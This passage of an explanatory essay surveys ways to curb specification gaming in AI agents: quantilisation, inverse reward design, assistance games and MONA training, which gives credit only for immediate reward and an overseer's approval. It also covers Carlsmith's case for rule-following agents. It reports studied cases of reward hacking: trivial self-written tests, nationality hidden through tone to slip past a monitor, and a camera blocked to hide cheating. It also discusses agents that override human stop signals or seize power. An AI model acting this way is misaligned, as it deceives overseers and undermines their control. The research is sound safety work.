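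Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out why this limits the damage. Let D(a) be the probability that people would take action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser takes it. The quantiliser gives actions below the cut-off a probability of zero. It scales up the rest so that they add up to 1, which means dividing by q. So no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely:

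Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

If action a causes harm h(a), which is never negative, then

Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) h(a).

The left side is the quantiliser's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm when people do the job.

Suppose people would be equally likely to choose any of 10,000 trading plans, and the most profitable one would crash the market at a cost of $1 billion.

| q | Plans it picks from | Chance of a crash | Expected harm |
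|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitates people) | 10,000 | 0.01% | $100,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | $1 million |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1% | $10 million |
| 0.0001 (takes the top plan) | 1 | 100% | $1 billion |

The designers do not need to know that the crash is possible, because the bound holds for any harm they left out of the proxy. Like a satisficer, a quantiliser is not a maximiser. It also undermines the third premise of the copying argument, that the agent can find and build the pattern. If no person would ever start filling the galaxy with molecular smiley faces, the quantiliser never will either.

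The usual penalty for drifting from a starting policy limits only an average over all answers, so a policy can still make rare answers far more likely. In Kwa and colleagues' example, a policy could make one-in-a-billion answers ten million times as likely for a very small penalty. A quantiliser with q at 0.1 could make them at most ten times as likely.

The bound becomes much weaker if the agent makes a series of choices. Suppose some harm occurs only if the agent makes a particular choice five days in a row. A quantiliser that chooses afresh each day with q at 0.1 could make that sequence up to 100,000 (10⁵) times as likely. If it instead picked one plan for all five days, the factor would stay at ten, but it would need a good idea of how people behave over the whole period.

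The bound also assumes that the proxy leaves out only harms. Carey considers a proxy that leaves out benefits too. Suppose half of what people do has a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100, so that the hidden effects average zero. If all the harmful actions score higher on the proxy, a quantiliser with q at 0.5 picks only those, and its average hidden effect is −100. If hidden benefits and harms can both be unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

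Even where the bound holds, it limits harm but does not guarantee improvement. Best-of-n selection has a similar bound, because an answer can be selected only if it is among the n drawn, so its probability rises by at most a factor of n. Gao and colleagues' gold scores still fell when n became large.

Carey tested quantilisers on three tasks, with human players providing the ordinary actions. In each task, a reinforcement learning agent gamed the proxy it was maximising.

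| Task | Proxy | What the maximiser did | Quantilisers compared with plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car out of a valley to a finish line | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill | Somewhat worse |
| Make a one-legged robot hop forward | How far it leans forward | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better with q at 0.01, otherwise little better |
| Play pinball without trapping the ball | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

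The quantilisers did better than the maximiser on the true objective in all three tasks. But in two of them, copying the human players would have worked slightly better. Pinball was the only task for which Carey's theory gave a guarantee, and hopping was the one where quantilisers did best. So the paper supports quantilisers over maximisers much more strongly than over imitation.

These quantilisers learned by imitating the top-ranked recordings of human play. That kind of training is harder to arrange for an agent with a wide range of tasks. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research group Forethought, a supporter of risk-averse AIs said that how to train quantilisers is an open problem. Risk-averse AIs would still maximise expected utility, but they would value additional resources less the more they had, so they would have less reason to gamble on seizing a large amount.

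### Agents unsure of their goal

Another approach is to make the agent uncertain about what the score should be. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *inverse reward design*, in which an agent treats the reward function its designers wrote as evidence of what they wanted in the situations they had in mind. This weakens the copying argument's fourth premise, that nothing else in the goal rules the pattern out, because other interpretations of the goal now count against the pattern.

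Suppose the designers of the household robot tested it only in homes without posters. Their reward of one point per detected smile would have worked equally well there whether they wanted detected smiles or smiling people. The robot therefore gives each interpretation a 50% probability.

| Plan | If designers want detected smiles | If designers want smiling people | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
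| Tell a joke | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hold up a poster | 24 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

A robot that maximises the average across interpretations still holds up the poster, so uncertainty alone does not prevent gaming. A robot that judges each plan by its worst case tells the joke, but it would also reject an excellent but unusual plan if even one interpretation counted against it.

In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine both try to maximise the person's true reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine may then have a reason to let the person stop it. Suppose its plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Going ahead is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. If the machine instead waits, and the person stops the plan whenever it is bad, the average is 8.

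This reason weakens as the machine becomes more confident. At 99%, going ahead is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9, so the machine goes ahead if asking reduces the value of waiting by more than 0.2. This is fine if its confidence is justified. But if the correct interpretation was never among those it considered, more evidence may make it confident in a wrong one, and it will ignore the person for the same reason.

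### Rewarding steps that an overseer can understand

In *MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose changing how training gives credit. Rohin Shah, who also made the argument about utility functions, is the senior author on this Google DeepMind study.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for all the rewards that follow it. MONA gives it credit only for the immediate reward and for an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at each step, and A₁ is the overseer's approval of the first step, training chooses the first action to maximise

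r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … in ordinary reinforcement learning (ignoring discounting), and

r₁ + A₁ in MONA.

MONA weakens the premise that the agent can find and build the pattern. Ordinary training could reinforce an early investment, such as developing a printing press for smiles, once the press produced smiles. A MONA agent would get credit for that investment only if the overseer thought it was a sensible way to make a family happy.

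Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three experiments. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A grader checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and programs that passed them without solving the problem. The MONA model earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests. Both models received the same rewards for each step. The only difference was that ordinary training also let the program's score reinforce the choice of tests.

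In the second experiment, a model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application based only on the rewritten version. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

The data favoured Welsh applicants over English ones, and ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, the model presented the figures as a strength. When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, the model stressed how little money was left. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

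The monitor seems to have mattered less than one might expect. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary model still conveyed nationality only through tone. They think this is because the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

In the third experiment, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a grid with two blocks earns 1 point for pushing a block into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step it takes. A camera ends the game when it sees a block go in. An agent that optimised far enough ahead blocked the camera's view with one block and then pushed both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed one in, as intended. When the researchers made the overseer's approval less accurate, the agent needed to optimise over more steps to do the task well, but the researchers could still find a number of steps that avoided the cheating.

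MONA does not prevent cheating that takes only one step. The programming model could still write a program that just lists the expected answers to its tests, and a chatbot could still flatter its users. The agent also has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the step it is taking now. MONA removes only the incentive for multi-step cheating that comes from this training, so the agent might still cheat over several steps because of something it learned elsewhere.

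The approval must also not depend on the actual outcome. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with a fixed copy of the model. The copy made the loan decision from each summary, and the researchers rewarded the summary according to the result. The model again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the fixed copy responded to that tone.

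MONA most clearly limits what an agent can do when a good strategy looks bad. AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol baffled experts, who understood only later that it was brilliant. A human overseer would probably not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for current systems, where they think detecting and fixing reward hacking is still enough.

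*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the original contrast using the published code, then tried approval from a trained classifier. The resulting agents did not go back to cheating, but they optimised the task itself poorly. This was a pilot study of a toy problem, but developers of real systems would also have to rely on imperfect approval.

### Rules about actions

The copying argument's fourth premise fails most directly if an agent has a rule against the actions needed to make the pattern. Such a rule governs what the agent does now. Carlsmith's example is an agent that will not lie, even if it expects that telling the truth now will lead it to tell five lies later. He would like AI systems to treat instructions the same way, checking whether each action follows them rather than trying to maximise how much they obey over time. Such a system would let people switch it off,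 even though it could then follow no further instructions.

He argues that these systems can tolerate more error in their values than unconstrained maximisers can. He accepts that if an AI's long-term values are slightly wrong and it optimises for them extremely hard, the result will be roughly worthless to people. He also thinks the usual argument implies that an AI with perfect long-term values would take over the world, though it would then do good things with it. But a system that follows instructions and refuses to seize power can have imperfect values, as long as it recognises and rejects the dangerous options it actually encounters.

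Carlsmith compares this to the difference between recognising cats in photographs and creating the most cat-like image possible. A classifier with a slightly strange concept of a cat can still label nearly all ordinary photographs correctly. Searching for the image it scores highest is much more likely to expose that strangeness, as it did with Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images. Similarly, an AI might care about "schmonesty", which differs from honesty in a few odd cases, and still refuse to lie whenever it matters.

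The main difficulty is that an agent may look for a plan that is nearly as bad as the forbidden one but does not break the rule. Suppose a filter catches 999 of every 1,000 dangerous plans. If the agent considers one dangerous plan, that plan has a 0.1% chance of getting through. But if the agent ranks plans by profit and the top 10,000 are all dangerous, about ten will get through, and the agent will choose the most profitable of those. So Carlsmith's argument is strongest for agents that do not search very hard or that have few dangerous options. He recommends limiting those options as well as shaping the AI's motives.

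Omohundro was more pessimistic about such limits. He imagined giving a system a revulsion against changing its own code, and expected it to treat this as a problem to solve, perhaps by building another agent to do the work. The designers would then have to forbid building such agents too. But a system that accepted the purpose of the rule would have no reason to look for a way round it.

Designers also have to decide how much weight to give a rule. If the penalty for lying is 50 points, the agent will tell a lie that gains it 60. If the penalty is a million points, even a 0.01% chance that an ordinary sentence is misleading carries an expected penalty of 100, and the agent may refuse to say anything useful. Carlsmith thinks absolute prohibitions are probably a bad idea for AI systems, so the weights will have to be finite. The rules would then work rather like the weak constraints in Loosemore's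 swarm, and strong enough competing considerations could outweigh them.

He is encouraged by how well current chatbots follow instructions, even in unfamiliar situations. He thinks that if more powerful systems are about as reliable, people could use the great majority of them to deal with the few that go wrong. The tests of cheating are less encouraging, since models sometimes cheated even when the rules or their instructions forbade it. Those tests gave the models a score to pursue, and models need to follow rules under that kind of pressure.

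Carlsmith is optimistic mainly about systems of intermediate ability, which he hopes could help make later ones safe. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strangely motivated AIs that are smarter than people to turn down chances to take power. If people have to rely on them in this way at all, he wants them to move quickly to a different arrangement.
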